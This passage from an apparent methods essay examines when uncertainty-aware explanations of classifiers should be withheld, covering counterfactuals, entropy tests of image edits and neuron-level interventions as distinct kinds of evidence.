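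In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that some predictions should have no feature-based explanation. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the model has learned too little about that kind of input for the features it uses to mean much, so it is more useful to report that the model lacks relevant training. When epistemic uncertainty is low, they recommend a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high, and a list of important features if both are low.

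Their experiments on ten tabular datasets support the recommendation about counterfactuals, but how strongly depends on how they measured aleatoric uncertainty. Each counterfactual was the nearest training example with a different label. When they measured uncertainty from neighbouring examples, higher uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals on every dataset (rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89). With the usual ensemble measure, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30. Some relation is almost inevitable, because a point where classes overlap has examples of other classes nearby.

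The evidence for withholding explanations of images is weaker. Zhu and colleagues show the MNIST digit with the highest epistemic uncertainty next to its counterfactual, which is of no use to the viewer, but one extreme case is not enough to set the threshold. The experiment with hats and glasses is a counterexample to always withholding explanations when uncertainty is high, because the uncertainty came from missing training data and the explanation correctly showed what was missing.

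When epistemic uncertainty is high, a reasonable compromise is to report which unfamiliar feature appears to be responsible, but make no claims about how the classifier tells classes apart. If removing a person's glasses makes an ensemble agree, the result suggests collecting more photographs of people with glasses, but not that glasses are evidence for or against either class. The researcher would need an ensemble or a separate measure of familiarity to know when this caution is necessary.

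### Three claims that need different evidence

A claim that the classifier's output responds to a particular edit is about a single image. Testing it requires measuring the entropy before and after the edit, with the reconstruction as the baseline. If the claim names a feature, such as the loop of a 9, the edit must change that feature and as little else as possible. A control edit of similar size, such as a small change to the tail, helps show that the classifier does not respond equally to any change.

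Showing that a feature matters across many images requires making the same edit to a representative sample, preferably of photographs that weren't used to find the feature. If closing the loop lowered the entropy by an average of 0.40 nats on 100 uncertain 9s, while the control edits lowered it by 0.03, that would be good evidence that the feature matters for uncertain 9s, but not for 6s or for 9s in general. An average can also hide an effect. If an edit lowers the entropy by 0.40 nats on half the images and raises it by 0.40 on the other half, the average change is zero even though the feature matters for every image. Lang and colleagues found that the five attributes with the most influence on an age classifier's output for one face were not the ones with the largest average effect.

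Showing that a particular internal computation uses the feature requires experiments inside the network. Even a perfectly isolated edit shows only that the change in the image affects the output, not which computations produce the effect. Testing the edit on other classifiers can show whether the response is common, but it does not identify those computations either. In the fiddler crab experiment by Augustin and colleagues, adding sand raised a neuron's activation and also changed the classifier's confidence. The sand could have caused both changes without the neuron influencing the confidence.

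To test the neuron's role, a researcher could add the sand while holding the neuron at its original value. If the sand normally lowers the entropy by 0.50 nats but by only 0.05 when the neuron is fixed, most of the effect depends on that neuron. The reverse experiment would leave the photograph unchanged and set the neuron to the value it takes when sand is present. A similar fall in entropy would show that the neuron's activation is enough to produce the effect. A negative result is harder to interpret, because several neurons may carry the same information, and the others can compensate when one is fixed.
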